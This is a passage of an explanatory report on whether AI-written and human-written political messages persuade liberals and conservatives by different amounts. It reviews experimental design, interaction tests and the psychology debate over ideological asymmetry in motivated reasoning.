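# Does AI-written political text persuade liberals and conservatives differently?

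## What an asymmetric persuasion effect is

Political persuasion is asymmetric when text shifts the views of readers on one side of politics more than those of readers on the other, or when text that leans one way is more persuasive than text that leans the opposite way. The question has become more important because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce large amounts of political argument for either side.

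In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had Americans read AI-written summaries of two historical events. Summaries with a liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives toward more liberal opinions, while those with a conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

This could be because liberals would not change their views, or because the conservative summaries may have been weaker writing. Distinguishing these explanations requires a few terms and a little arithmetic. The first term, slant, means framing, emphasis or selection that favours one political side, whether or not the facts are accurate.

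### Experiments and subgroups

Most of the evidence comes from randomized experiments. Researchers recruit hundreds or thousands of people and randomly assign them either to read the persuasive text or to join a comparison group that reads something else or nothing. Afterwards everyone answers the same opinion questions. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, so a difference in their answers beyond what luck would produce is the effect of the text.

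The measured effect depends partly on what the comparison group reads. Shu and colleagues gave theirs the Wikipedia account of the same events. If that account leaned slightly left, a left-slanted summary would differ from it less, and a right-slanted one more, than either would from a neutral text.

A subgroup effect is the text's effect within one group, such as conservatives. Researchers estimate it by comparing conservatives who read the text with similar conservatives who did not. They should ask about ideology before anyone reads anything, because the text might change who counts as a conservative.

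### Two slants, two kinds of reader

The simplest complete design tests a left-slanted text and a right-slanted text on both liberals and conservatives, which gives four subgroup effects. Each effect is measured as movement toward the text's own side. For example, if the right-slanted text moved liberals four points to the right on a 100-point opinion scale, that effect would be 4.

| | Liberal readers | Conservative readers |
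|---|---|---|
| Left-slanted text | 2 | 6 |
| Right-slanted text | 4 | 2 |

The direction gap is the effect of left-slanted texts minus the effect of right-slanted texts, each averaged over both groups of readers. Left-slanted texts move readers 4 points on average (the mean of 2 and 6) and right-slanted texts move them 3 (the mean of 4 and 2), so the direction gap is 1 point.

The reader gap is how much more conservatives move than liberals, averaged over liberal and conservative texts. Conservatives move 4 points on average and liberals 3, so this gap is also 1 point.

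The opposition gap is how much more a text moves readers who start out opposed to it than readers who already agree. The effects on opposed readers are 6 and 4, which average 5, and both effects on readers who agree are 2. The opposition gap is therefore 3. This is the strongest pattern in the table, but it is not a difference between liberals and conservatives as such.

Now suppose the researchers only test text that argues against readers' existing views, a natural choice if they are worried that machines will change minds. They would then have only two of the four numbers, the 6 points that left-slanted text moved conservatives and the 4 points that right-slanted text moved liberals. They couldn't tell from these whether the 2-point gap comes from a difference between the texts or between the readers.

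The design cannot tell. Write *a* and *b* for the effects of left-slanted text on liberals and on conservatives, and *c* and *d* for the effects of right-slanted text on liberals and on conservatives. Then:

- direction gap = (*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*) / 2
- reader gap = (*b* + *d* − *a* − *c*) / 2
- direction gap + reader gap = *b* − *c*

When the two gaps are added, *a* and *d* cancel. This leaves the effect of left-slanted text on conservatives minus the effect of right-slanted text on liberals, here 6 − 4 = 2 (the sum of the two gaps, 1 + 1). Researchers would measure the same 6 and 4 under many other splits. If left-slanted text had moved liberals 3 points and right-slanted text had moved conservatives 1, the direction gap would be 2 and the reader gap zero. If those two numbers were swapped, the direction gap would be zero and the reader gap 2.

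Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran an experiment of this design with 6,157 people in November 2025. Chatbots argued for a $15 federal minimum wage, or for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, with people who opposed the policy, and against it with people who supported it. All four models had larger effects when they argued for the policies, the more Democratic position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of about 26 percentage points when arguing for the policies and 12 when arguing against them. For Grok 4, the weakest of the four, the effects were 17 and 8.

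Chen and colleagues offer several possible explanations for this result. The models may argue better for the Democratic side, or people with the conservative view may be easier to persuade. They also mention that the result could reflect who joins Prolific, the online panel they recruited from, or which issues they chose. Their groups were opponents and supporters of a particular policy, who overlap only roughly with conservatives and liberals.

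Separating the two gaps requires the other half of the table, the effects on readers who already agree with the message. These give *a* − *d*, which equals the direction gap minus the reader gap. With both the sum and the difference of the two gaps, one can calculate each gap.

Even a full table of effects doesn't show what caused the pattern. Suppose every text is equally strong and moves everyone 4 points, except that conservatives discount what they dislike and move only 2 when the text leans left. The reader gap is then −1, as expected, but the direction gap is also −1, even though the texts are equally strong. A difference in how readers respond can therefore look like a difference between left-leaning and right-leaning texts.

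### Where an asymmetry can come from

The oldest explanation for an asymmetric persuasion effect is the readers' psychology. Motivated reasoning means judging information by whether its conclusion is welcome, and the asymmetry hypothesis is that conservatives resist unwelcome political information more than liberals do. Its supporters cite a large body of research in which conservatives report a greater need for certainty, and argue that this need produces the bias. In two national survey experiments reported in *Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Guay and Johnston (2021) found little evidence for the hypothesis and no evidence that a need for certainty produces the bias.

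Researchers can randomly assign texts to readers, but they can't randomly assign ideology. Conservatives and liberals also differ in age, religion, education and much else, any of which might explain why a text works better on one group. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) illustrates the problem with simulated data on a stress-reduction programme. The programme appeared to help neurotic people more, but the women in the data were more neurotic than the men, and the apparent role of neuroticism vanished once the analysis let the programme's effect differ by sex. The subgroup difference was still real, and a clinic could have used it to decide whom to enrol, but neuroticism wasn't the reason for it. Likewise, a difference in how much a text persuades liberals and conservatives shows which group moves more, but not whether their politics is the reason.

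A difference in the quality of the texts is often a better explanation. If an experiment uses only one left-slanted and one right-slanted text, a clumsy text will make its whole side look unpersuasive. AI-written text can have latent slant, which nobody asked for, as well as prompted slant, which appears because someone instructed the model to take a side. Shu and colleagues suggest that their liberal summaries may have matched the model's latent slant, while the conservative instruction went against it. If so, the conservative summaries may have failed to persuade liberals because the model wrote them less well.

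The measured effect also depends on how much room is left on the answer scale. Someone who already gives the most liberal answer available cannot give a more liberal one, however persuasive the text. When the measured change is small because the reader started near the end of the scale, it is called a ceiling effect. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, describe it as answers bunching near the limit, where the measure stops responding to changes in what it is supposed to measure.

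Ceilings limit measured persuasion most among readers who already agree with a text, so they tend to inflate the opposition gap. Both 2s in the invented table could be ceiling effects. Ceilings can also create a reader gap if an experiment happens to use issues on which liberals hold extreme views and conservatives hold moderate ones. Rohrer and Arslan simulated two groups that responded identically, then capped the scale, and the group nearer the cap appeared to respond less. The false difference disappeared when they used a statistical model that treats a top answer as "at least this high". Ceilings can also hide real differences, as they did in Šimkovic and Träuble's simulations.

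Even without a ceiling, which group shows the larger effect can also depend on how the effect is measured. In another of Rohrer and Arslan's simulated examples, a mentoring programme cuts the share of remote workers who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site workers who quit from 46.0% to 32.1%. It is correct to say that mentoring had a much larger effect on on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), and also that it had a much larger effect on remote workers as a proportion of those who would have quit (76% against 30%). Persuasion researchers face the same problem whenever they reduce a five-point answer to support or no support, as Chen and colleagues did for their main results, because the number of people who cross that line depends partly on how many were already close to it.

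The remaining possible explanation is trust in the source, since the same words may work differently on people who think the speaker is against them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held. Warning people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Readers on the right may therefore be more suspicious of the same argument from ChatGPT, which would lower the reader gap regardless of how open readers are to persuasion in general.

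### Significant in one group, not in the other

Reports of asymmetry are very often based on a text having a statistically significant effect on one group but not on another. An effect is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. In practice, this means the estimate is at least about twice its standard error (the typical size of its random error). A significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ, because the difference between the two effects may not itself be statistically significant (Gelman and Stern, 2006).

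Gelman's 2005 blog post of nearly the same title gives an example in which one effect is 25 and another is 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is well above the threshold for statistical significance and the second is well below it. The difference between them is 15, but its standard error combines the uncertainty of both effects, √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

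Trained scientists often make this error. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 articles in leading journals and found 157 in which the error could have occurred and 79 in which it did. In about a third of those 79, the missing test would have been significant anyway, so a claim that rests on the error can still be true.

A claim of asymmetric persuasion needs an interaction test, which checks whether the effects in two subgroups differ from each other, not just whether each differs from zero. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's sample, a warning about bias had a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 40% of the time if the groups did not differ (p = 0.40), and they do not treat it as a difference. Such a result does not prove that the effects are equal, because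 interaction tests need far larger samples than tests of a single effect, and a small study can miss a real gap.

The same caution applies to the conservative summaries in Shu and colleagues' experiment. They had a significant effect on conservatives and non-significant effects on liberals and moderates, but those separate results don't test whether the effects differ between groups. Shu and colleagues also report a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for "no effect" directly and strongly favours no effect on liberals. This is better evidence than a non-significant result alone, but it still doesn't compare liberals with the other groups.

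Two significant effects can also differ from each other. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude's effects of 26 and 12 points have standard errors of 5.6 and 4.5. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference of 14 points has a standard error of about 7, which puts it right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The difference for GPT-5 is smaller, at 9 points, but its standard error is only about 3, so the evidence for it is stronger.

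### Party, ideology and country

Some experiments divide readers into liberals and conservatives, and others into Democrats and Republicans. These groups overlap, but not completely. In Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026), 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative, but only 59% of Democrats called themselves liberal. Another 32% of Democrats called themselves moderate and 8% conservative. Independents were more mixed, with 47% calling themselves moderate, 27% conservative and 24% liberal. Many surveys count independents who lean toward a party as members of it. Pew Research Center's *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology* (April 2026) included these leaners and found that 60% of Democrats placed themselves left of centre and 73% of Republicans placed themselves right of centre.

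Democrats are a more ideologically mixed group than Republicans, who are fairly uniform. If moderates were easier to persuade than people with strong views, Democrats could look more open to persuasion than Republicans even if committed liberals and committed conservatives responded identically.

Most of the evidence is also American, including the AI experiments above and much of the older work. The meta-analysis of 51 studies at the centre of the psychological debate concerns the left and right of US politics, as Baron and Jost (2019) note in *False Equivalence*, their critique of it. In these studies, "liberal" and "conservative" have their American meanings, and the issues are American ones, such as the federal minimum wage. If American conservatives respond differently from liberals, the cause could be conservatism or the Republican Party of the 2020s, and a sample from one country can't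 separate the two.

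## The debate over whether conservatives and liberals reason differently

Psychologists have long argued about whether people on the right think more rigidly than people on the left. Theodor Adorno and his co-authors started the argument in 1950 with *The Authoritarian Personality*, in which they attributed both extreme conservative views and black-and-white thinking to deep-seated conflicts. Critics soon replied that extremists on the left were just as inflexible. The argument matters for persuasion because rigid people should be harder to persuade, so if rigidity is more common on one side, the same text should move that side less.

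### The case for asymmetry

Jost, Glaser and colleagues (2003) developed the modern version of the idea that conservatives and liberals reason differently. In *Political conservatism as motivated social cognition*, they argued that people hold conservative views partly because those views meet psychological needs. Conservatism favours keeping things as they are, and familiar arrangements reassure people who dislike uncertainty or feel threatened.

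Jost and colleagues pooled 88 samples from 12 countries, with 22,818 cases, to see which traits correlated with conservatism. The correlation was .34 for dogmatism and intolerance of ambiguity, and .50 for anxiety about death. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so .34 corresponds to about 12%. Conservatives also scored lower on openness to experience (−.32) and tolerance of uncertainty (−.27).

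Jost returned to the question in 2017 with much more data. According to a summary by the NYU Center for Data Science, he found that conservatives scored higher on dogmatism, cognitive rigidity and the need for closure (the wish to have a firm answer and stop thinking). Liberals scored higher on cognitive reflection and the need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking). *The Politics of Fear* (Jost, Stern and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 134 studies, with nearly 370,000 participants, on the part of the theory that concerns threat.

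These correlations don't measure how people respond to arguments. The asymmetry hypothesis also assumes that people who need certainty will resist information that unsettles their beliefs. That assumption sounds reasonable, and it matters whether it is true. Guay and Johnston point out that if conservatives really were less open to information that conflicts with their political identity, politicians on the right would also be less accountable to their voters.

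### How large the differences in disposition are

The link between conservatism and rigidity looks smaller in recent work than it did in 2003. *A critical evaluation and research agenda for the study of psychological dispositions* (Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) draws on a meta-analysis led by Thomas Costello, which pools about 700 estimates from more than 180,000 people in 35 countries. The average correlation was about .13, so conservatism and rigidity share less than 2% of their variation. If we treat liberals and conservatives as two groups of equal size, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 57% of the time.

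The results also varied so much that a new study would be as likely to find a strong link as a weak one in the opposite direction. The link was mainly with social conservatism, which concerns cultural controversies, and much less with economic conservatism. Studies of students, who make up a large share of the Western samples, found larger differences than studies of the general population.

Part of the correlation probably comes from the questionnaires. The Wilson–Patterson conservatism scale, for instance, asks about modern art, jazz and horoscopes as well as the death penalty and legal abortion, because its designers wanted to capture a general dislike of uncertainty. People who dislike uncertainty therefore score as more conservative almost by definition. Costello's team found that the association between rigidity and conservatism was .159 when people described themselves in questionnaires,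 but only .065 when they took performance tests, such as puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

Several well-known experiments on behaviour have also failed to replicate. In one, 58 students played BeanFest, a game in which players explore unfamiliar objects that may help or harm them, and the conservative students approached fewer objects. Christopher Johnston and Gabriel Madson repeated this experiment and a similar one on attention to angry faces, using four samples totalling 4,689 people, and found no difference between liberals and conservatives in either. Another team used the same images and procedures as a 2008 study but failed to replicate its finding that conservatives have stronger bodily reactions to threatening images.

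It isn't clear that temperament comes before politics. Some studies that followed the same people over time found that political views changed how people described their personalities about as much as personality changed their views. American studies have linked childhood traits to adult political attitudes, but a British one found no such link.

Arceneaux and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the asymmetry hypothesis is weak and narrow, but they don't claim the hypothesis is false. Its defenders dispute how small the differences between liberals and conservatives are. A 2024 restatement of Jost's position, *The psychology of left right political polarization and an experimental intervention*, accepts that some are small but counts others as medium or large. But the differences it considers include attitudes and values as well as thinking styles, and nobody doubts that liberals and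 conservatives differ in their values.

### The case for symmetry

The rival view starts from an argument by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, that people protect their standing in groups that matter to them. The Cultural Cognition Project's *The Ideological Symmetry of Motivated Reasoning* defines *identity-protective cognition* as dismissing information that threatens the status of such a group or one's own connection to it. Democrats and Republicans both belong to such groups, so on this account both should dismiss information that threatens them.

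Kahan's theory also implies that if people reason to defend their group, those who reason well should defend it better. This contradicts the common assumption that bias comes from not thinking hard enough. Kahan tested the idea with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles that measures whether people check their first intuition. The participants judged evidence about how closed-minded people of opposing ideologies are. The Cultural Cognition Project reports that those disposed to reflect showed more motivated reasoning. So even if liberals were somewhat more reflective than conservatives, they might not be any fairer to the other side.

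Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford have made a related argument about prejudice. Researchers had often concluded that conservatives were more hostile to other groups, but they had mostly asked about groups that lean left. Arceneaux and colleagues report that when researchers ask about a wider range of groups, people on the left and the right are about equally biased against those with opposing worldviews.

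Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, describe an experiment in which people considered whether to sacrifice a man in a moral dilemma. Liberals were less willing to do so when he had a stereotypically Black name than when he had a stereotypically white one, while the name made no difference to conservatives. In a companion experiment about accidental civilian deaths, conservatives were more forgiving when American forces caused the deaths than when Iraqi forces did, while liberals judged both alike. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would have concluded that only one side was biased.

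### Judging identical evidence

To compare liberals and conservatives fairly, researchers need to show both the same material. In a *matched-information design*, everyone evaluates material that is identical except for one detail that makes it welcome or unwelcome.

The classic example is a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment descriptions of invented studies on whether it deters murder. Different versions described the same methods but different results. Both groups rated the research as better when it supported their own view. In a 2003 experiment, Geoffrey Cohen showed Democrats and Republicans a welfare policy and told them that either most congressional Democrats or most congressional Republicans strongly supported it. Both groups liked the policy more when their own party supported it.

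Ditto and colleagues collected 51 American experiments of this kind, with 18,815 participants. Few of the original researchers had set out to compare liberals with conservatives, and most hadn't reported the two groups separately, so Ditto's team asked them for the data. For each experiment, the team calculated a correlation between whether the material was welcome and how favourably people rated it. The average was .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives. Both correspond to rating welcome material about half a standard deviation higher than unwelcome.

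Ditto and colleagues also calculated the difference between the two groups within each experiment and then averaged those differences, the comparison an interaction test requires. The average was .009, with a 95% confidence interval from −.020 to .038. This interval rules out a large overall difference in either direction, at least for experiments like these.

An average near zero can still hide real differences, and here it probably does. By their estimate, the true difference in a given experiment could lie anywhere from −.175 (more bias among liberals) to .175 (more among conservatives). They compared the six topics that appeared in at least three experiments:

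| Topic | Experiments | Bias among liberals | Bias among conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital punishment | 6 | .196 | .300 |
| Presidential behaviour | 5 | .298 | .254 |
| Welfare | 4 | .298 | .316 |
| Environment | 4 | .310 | .362 |
| Abortion | 3 | .226 | .137 |
| Gun control | 3 | .225 | .238 |

The differences between topics were not statistically significant, but with three to six experiments per topic, only very large differences would have been. Individual experiments differed much more than topics did. In one on health care, the bias was .106 among liberals and .449 among conservatives. In one on gun control, it was .270 among liberals and −.248 among conservatives, so the conservatives preferred the evidence against their own side.

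That last result points to a weakness in the design. Suppose liberals and conservatives are equally biased, and each group rates a study one point higher on a ten-point scale when it likes the conclusion. Suppose also that the version with the liberal conclusion is more believable, so that a neutral reader would give it 5.5 points and the other version 5. Liberals will then rate the two versions 6.5 and 5, a gap of 1.5. Conservatives will rate their own side's version 6 and the other 5.5, a gap of 0.5. Liberals will appear three times as biased only because the version they liked was more believable.

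In general, the apparent difference in bias equals the true difference plus twice any advantage that one version has in plausibility. A single matched experiment therefore can't separate a difference between readers from a difference between texts, even though it seems designed to. In the gun-control experiment, liberals and conservatives probably both found the liberal-friendly version more credible, which would explain why conservatives appeared biased against their own side. Pooling 51 experiments helps if such mismatches favour each side about equally often, but it can't remove a mismatch that usually favours the same side.

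### Baron and Jost's objections

In *False Equivalence*, Jonathan Baron and John Jost rejected Ditto and colleagues' conclusion. They first objected that the original researchers had chosen their issues and materials for purposes other than comparing liberals and conservatives. Someone who only wants to demonstrate partisan bias will naturally look for issues on which both sides are likely to show it. They argued that this biased the evidence against finding a difference.

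Ditto, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that the experiments covered most of the major disputes in American politics, including gun control, abortion, immigration and tax. They thought it just as likely that researchers, most of whom are liberal, had chosen topics that made liberals look good. They also pointed out that strong feelings on both sides don't guarantee equal bias. For example, Democrats and Republicans might care equally about their parties, while only Republicans judge a policy by its party label.

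Baron and Jost wanted a sample of topics large enough to represent political disagreement as a whole. Ditto and colleagues doubted that anyone could define the full set of topics, let alone sample from it. They are probably right, but this also limits their own conclusion. If nobody can define a representative set of topics, it is hard to say how far their average over 51 experiments applies to liberals and conservatives beyond those experiments.

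Another objection, from Baron and Jost, was that it makes no sense to talk about bias without a standard of what is true, and that the habits of mind that lead to truth are more common among liberals. Ditto and colleagues answered that accuracy and bias are different. Two people who reason equally well will reach different beliefs if one of them gets worse information, so if one side holds more false beliefs, the cause might be less reliable news sources rather than worse reasoning.

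This answer is convincing but incomplete, because experiments of this kind can't detect whether one side avoids unwelcome sources more than the other. Participants have to read what the researcher gives them. If conservatives mostly protect their views by avoiding such sources, they could still respond to a text just as liberals do when they read it. Ditto and colleagues reviewed the research on this and found several studies in which conservatives were more selective, several in which the two sides didn't differ, and a few in which liberals were more selective.

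Baron and Jost also denied that psychology is biased in favour of liberals, and thought researchers were more tempted to treat liberals and conservatives as equally at fault. Ditto and colleagues cited a survey in which most social psychologists said they would discriminate against conservatives, at least somewhat, in decisions such as hiring and reviewing papers. They agreed that a preference for finding both sides equal would be as harmful as a bias towards liberals. Either bias could have shaped the literature, and neither group of researchers had a way to measure how much.

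### The prior-beliefs objection

Baron and Jost's most serious objection was that the experiments don't show bias, because a perfectly rational person would also judge a study partly by its result. If a study reported that smoking is good for the lungs, most people would sensibly conclude someone had made a mistake.

A reader can judge identical methods very differently without any motivated reasoning. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that capital punishment deters murder. She also believes that half of all studies are careful and reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that the other half are sloppy and reach it only 50% of the time. She can't tell from a study's description which kind it is. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, she should put the chance that a study is careful at 60% if it finds no deterrence and at only 34%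 if it finds deterrence.

Ditto and colleagues accept that prior beliefs should affect what someone concludes after reading a study, so they left out experiments that measured only people's general attitudes afterwards. They kept those that asked about the quality or acceptability of the material itself. In their view, people should judge a study's quality by its methods. Someone who judges it only by whether it agrees with what they already think could never learn that they were wrong.

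The calculation suggests that their safeguard is only partial. The reader had to guess the quality of the methods from the result because she had no other way to assess them, and most participants aren't trained to assess methods either. Ditto and colleagues similarly concede that following a trusted party may be a sensible shortcut when a policy is unfamiliar. When they asked 401 people online whether results like theirs demonstrate bias, over 90% said yes, but a poll can't settle the objection, which is about what is rational.

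A better design asks for a judgment on which prior beliefs have little bearing. In an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, people watched a video of a protest and judged whether the protesters' behaviour met the legal definition of intimidation. Their answers depended on whether they agreed with the cause, with a bias of .353 among liberals and .380 among conservatives. Believing that the other side's protesters are generally worse people is no reason to see different behaviour in the same video. Ditto and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people decided whether an ambiguous mark on a ballot should count as a vote. That design is also good, but the bias was only about .04 and not statistically significant, so the experiment adds little to their case.

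Another approach is to set a problem with a right answer. Participants might see crime figures for cities with and without a gun law and have to work out whether the law goes with more crime or less. The arithmetic is the same for everybody, so caution about unfamiliar research can't be the only reason people get it wrong mainly when the answer is unwelcome. Kahan and colleagues used a task of this kind on gun control, and in Ditto and colleagues' tabulation the bias was .072 among liberals and .352 among conservatives. Taken alone, this result supports the asymmetry hypothesis, but it comes from a single experiment with 397 people on one topic. People may also check their sums less carefully when the wrong answer looks plausible, so a difference in plausibility between the two versions of the task could still produce the gap.

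Researchers can also equalize beliefs before the experiment begins. Peter Ditto and others have done this outside politics and still found that people were more sceptical of information they didn't want to hear. This is much harder in politics, because political groups differ in their beliefs almost by definition.

Two defenders of the asymmetry hypothesis raised the prior-beliefs objection, but it does not support their hypothesis. If differences in judgment reflect prior beliefs and not bias, then an experiment in which conservatives show the larger difference is no better evidence of bias than one in which both sides show the same difference.

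### Experiments designed to compare the two sides

Guay and Johnston addressed both steps of the asymmetry argument in two national survey experiments. They randomly varied whether the information was welcome to participants, and one of their measures was a numeracy task. They also measured participants' need for certainty. They found little sign of an asymmetry between liberals and conservatives, and no sign that people with a greater need for certainty showed more motivated reasoning.

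The lack of a link between needs and bias is more damaging to the theory than another finding that the two sides are equally biased. Equal bias might come from conservatives' need for certainty and some unknown liberal tendency cancelling out. Without the link, though, the theory loses its explanation of why conservatives should resist more. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *A replication of Ideological asymmetries and the determinants of politically motivated reasoning*, reanalysed the study and checked for four possible problems, including a confound in the numeracy task, and found that none was a real problem.

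The newest evidence comes from an *adversarial collaboration*, in which researchers who disagree design a test together (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*). The team included Costello, Cory Clark (a co-author of the 51-study meta-analysis) and researchers who hold that rigidity is highest at both political extremes. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity but could agree on only one as fair: how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. A member who had not published in support of any of the positions ran the analysis.

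The 6,181 American participants rated the accuracy of political claims from 0 to 100, saw evidence for those claims, and rated them again. The claims came in pairs, such as that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. Each participant saw one claim from each pair, chosen at random. The researchers used a separate test with about 2,000 people to choose pairs that favoured neither side and sources that both sides trusted to a similar degree.

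Most people moved toward the evidence, but conservatives moved slightly less than liberals. In the first study, liberals moved 20.4 points on average and conservatives 17.7. In the second, which used blog posts as more realistic evidence, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. Conservatives moved about 87% as far as liberals in both studies. The averages cover claims that favour the left and claims that favour the right, so the differences of −2.7 and −1.9 points (conservatives minus liberals) approximate a reader gap. They don't measure it exactly, because neither study had a control group that rated the claims twice without seeing evidence, and some people may have moved only because they guessed what the researchers wanted.

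The differences were tiny, at .11 and .10 standard deviations. Bowes and colleagues give an even smaller figure, .05, for the two studies combined, but that probably understates the difference. People moved less in the second study whatever their politics, and it had about twice as many liberals as conservatives, so pooling everyone lowers the liberal average.

People with more extreme views also moved less than moderates, by a similarly small amount. The team agreed on these numbers but not on what they mean. Supporters of the asymmetry hypothesis can point out that conservatives moved less in both studies and that no significant result went the other way. Supporters of symmetry can reply that the differences were very small and disappeared when the team measured conservatism by attitudes on specific issues instead of by how people label themselves. It seems fairest to conclude that self-described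 conservatives in the United States in 2022 were a little harder to move, but that knowing someone's politics would hardly help predict how much they would move.

### What the debate predicts for persuasion

Most of the research above measures how people judge a message, but persuasion is about whether they change their minds afterwards. A reader who trusts a message less can still be persuaded more by it. For example, the imaginary reader who thought there was a 20% chance that capital punishment deters murder would give a study that finds deterrence only a 34% chance of being careful. By the same calculation, though, reading it should raise her belief in deterrence to 37%. A reader who started at 80% would think much better of the study, but his belief would rise only to 90%, partly because it had less room to rise.

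Liberals and conservatives could therefore be equally biased in judging evidence but not equally persuaded by it, or the reverse. Two people might also agree that a study is excellent but respond differently because only one of them thinks deterrence is what matters about the death penalty. Experiments that measure attitudes directly usually find that both sides shift in the same direction by about the same amount, which fits the symmetry hypothesis but would also fit a difference as small as the one Bowes and colleagues found.

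If the asymmetry hypothesis is right, left-slanted text should move conservatives less than equally good right-slanted text moves liberals. By Bowes and colleagues' figures, a message that moved liberals 10 points would move conservatives about 8.7.

The AI experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Shu and colleagues, described earlier, instead suggest that left-slanted text has more effect on readers who oppose it than right-slanted text does. A general tendency of conservatives to resist unwelcome information can't explain those results, because it would produce the opposite pattern. A general tendency of liberals to resist it more might, but nothing in this literature suggests a tendency strong enough to cut a message's effect by more than half, as Claude's results would require.

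The texts or topics are more likely explanations. In Ditto and colleagues' results, liberals look more biased in some experiments and conservatives in others, even though the average difference is almost zero. This shows how much topics can matter. Chen and colleagues used only two policies, too few to tell whether conservatives are easier to persuade in general or just on those two.

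## Persuasion experiments with human-written messages and slanted news

Political scientists ran persuasion experiments long before chatbots could write arguments. In a survey experiment, people read or watch one short message and then answer questions about their views. In a field experiment, people get slanted material in their ordinary lives, often for weeks. A natural experiment uses an accident, such as where a cable company places a channel, in place of random assignment. In most survey experiments, liberals and conservatives move by similar small amounts. Two of the best-known media studies find a larger difference between the two groups, in the opposite direction from the AI experiments.

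### Parallel updating

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that new information moves people on both sides in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. Democrats and Republicans may start and remain far apart, but each group shifts a little toward the argument. The book brings together 23 randomized experiments, according to EGAP's profile of Coppock.

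In a 2019 draft of the book, Coppock concedes that it would be easy to refute the strongest version of this claim, that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone. A large enough experiment will find some difference between almost any two groups. His example is a message that moves Democrats 3 percentage points and Republicans 5, a difference he thinks would rarely matter politically. But Republicans in this example move two-thirds further than Democrats, so "about the same amount" can include the kind of asymmetry this report is about.

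He is more certain that information doesn't push one side toward its conclusion and the other side away. None of his experiments found this pattern. The effects they found were small, typically about 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation for a message such as an op-ed or video advertisement. Ten days later, a third to a half of the effect remained.

One of the experiments used a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the Republican senator Rand Paul, who wanted to replace the tax code with a 14.5% flat tax. Coppock and two co-authors randomly assigned people to read it or not, then asked everyone how much they favoured a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7. They ran the experiment with about 1,000 Americans from an online labour market and again with policy professionals, such as journalists and congressional staff. Among people who hadn't read the op-ed, Republicans favoured the tax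 more than Democrats did, by over a point in the online sample and by about 2.5 points among the professionals. Reading the op-ed increased support in both parties by between half a point and a full point.

This result is reassuring, but the experiment used only a right-slanted text. If conservatives prefer their own side's arguments, that preference could have hidden any general resistance to persuasion.

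### Campaign advertisements

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 political advertisements of both slants on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks during the 2016 presidential campaign, a new sample of Americans saw either current campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance. The average political advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

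Unlike many researchers, they tested the difference between the parties directly. Democrats moved 0.035 points further than Republicans on the five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.035, so there was no clear sign of a difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.10. Any gap must therefore be small in absolute terms, but the average effect was so weak that Democrats could still have responded much more strongly than Republicans.

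The advertisements were also unbalanced, with 30 attacking Donald Trump and only 11 attacking Hillary Clinton, so a simple comparison of the parties mostly reflects how each responded to Democratic messages. Coppock and colleagues reported the effects by party and by the side the advertisement favoured. Pro-Democratic advertisements moved Democrats by 0.106 points, while pro-Republican ones moved them by −0.026, slightly away from the side the advertisement favoured. Republicans moved between 0.04 and 0.05 points toward whichever side the advertisement favoured.

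Applying the arithmetic from the first section to these four estimates gives a reader gap of 0.004 points, with a standard error of about 0.04 if we treat the estimates as independent. The apparent difference between Democrats and Republicans almost disappears when we weight both slants equally. The direction gap is larger, at 0.06 or 0.07 points in favour of the Democratic advertisements, but it is less than twice its standard error. The opposition gap is negative and about as large, because Democrats responded better to their own side's advertisements, but it isn't statistically significant either.

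The weekly results also show how easily a single experiment could mislead. Some advertisements appeared to shift opinion by almost half a point, in one case in the opposite direction to what the sponsor wanted, even though results varied no more across experiments than they would by chance. Coppock and colleagues point out that if only the significant results had been published, researchers might have built theories around the dates, candidates and messages in those experiments. Selective publication could also give rise to a theory of why one party is easier to persuade.

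### Arguments against a party's own leader

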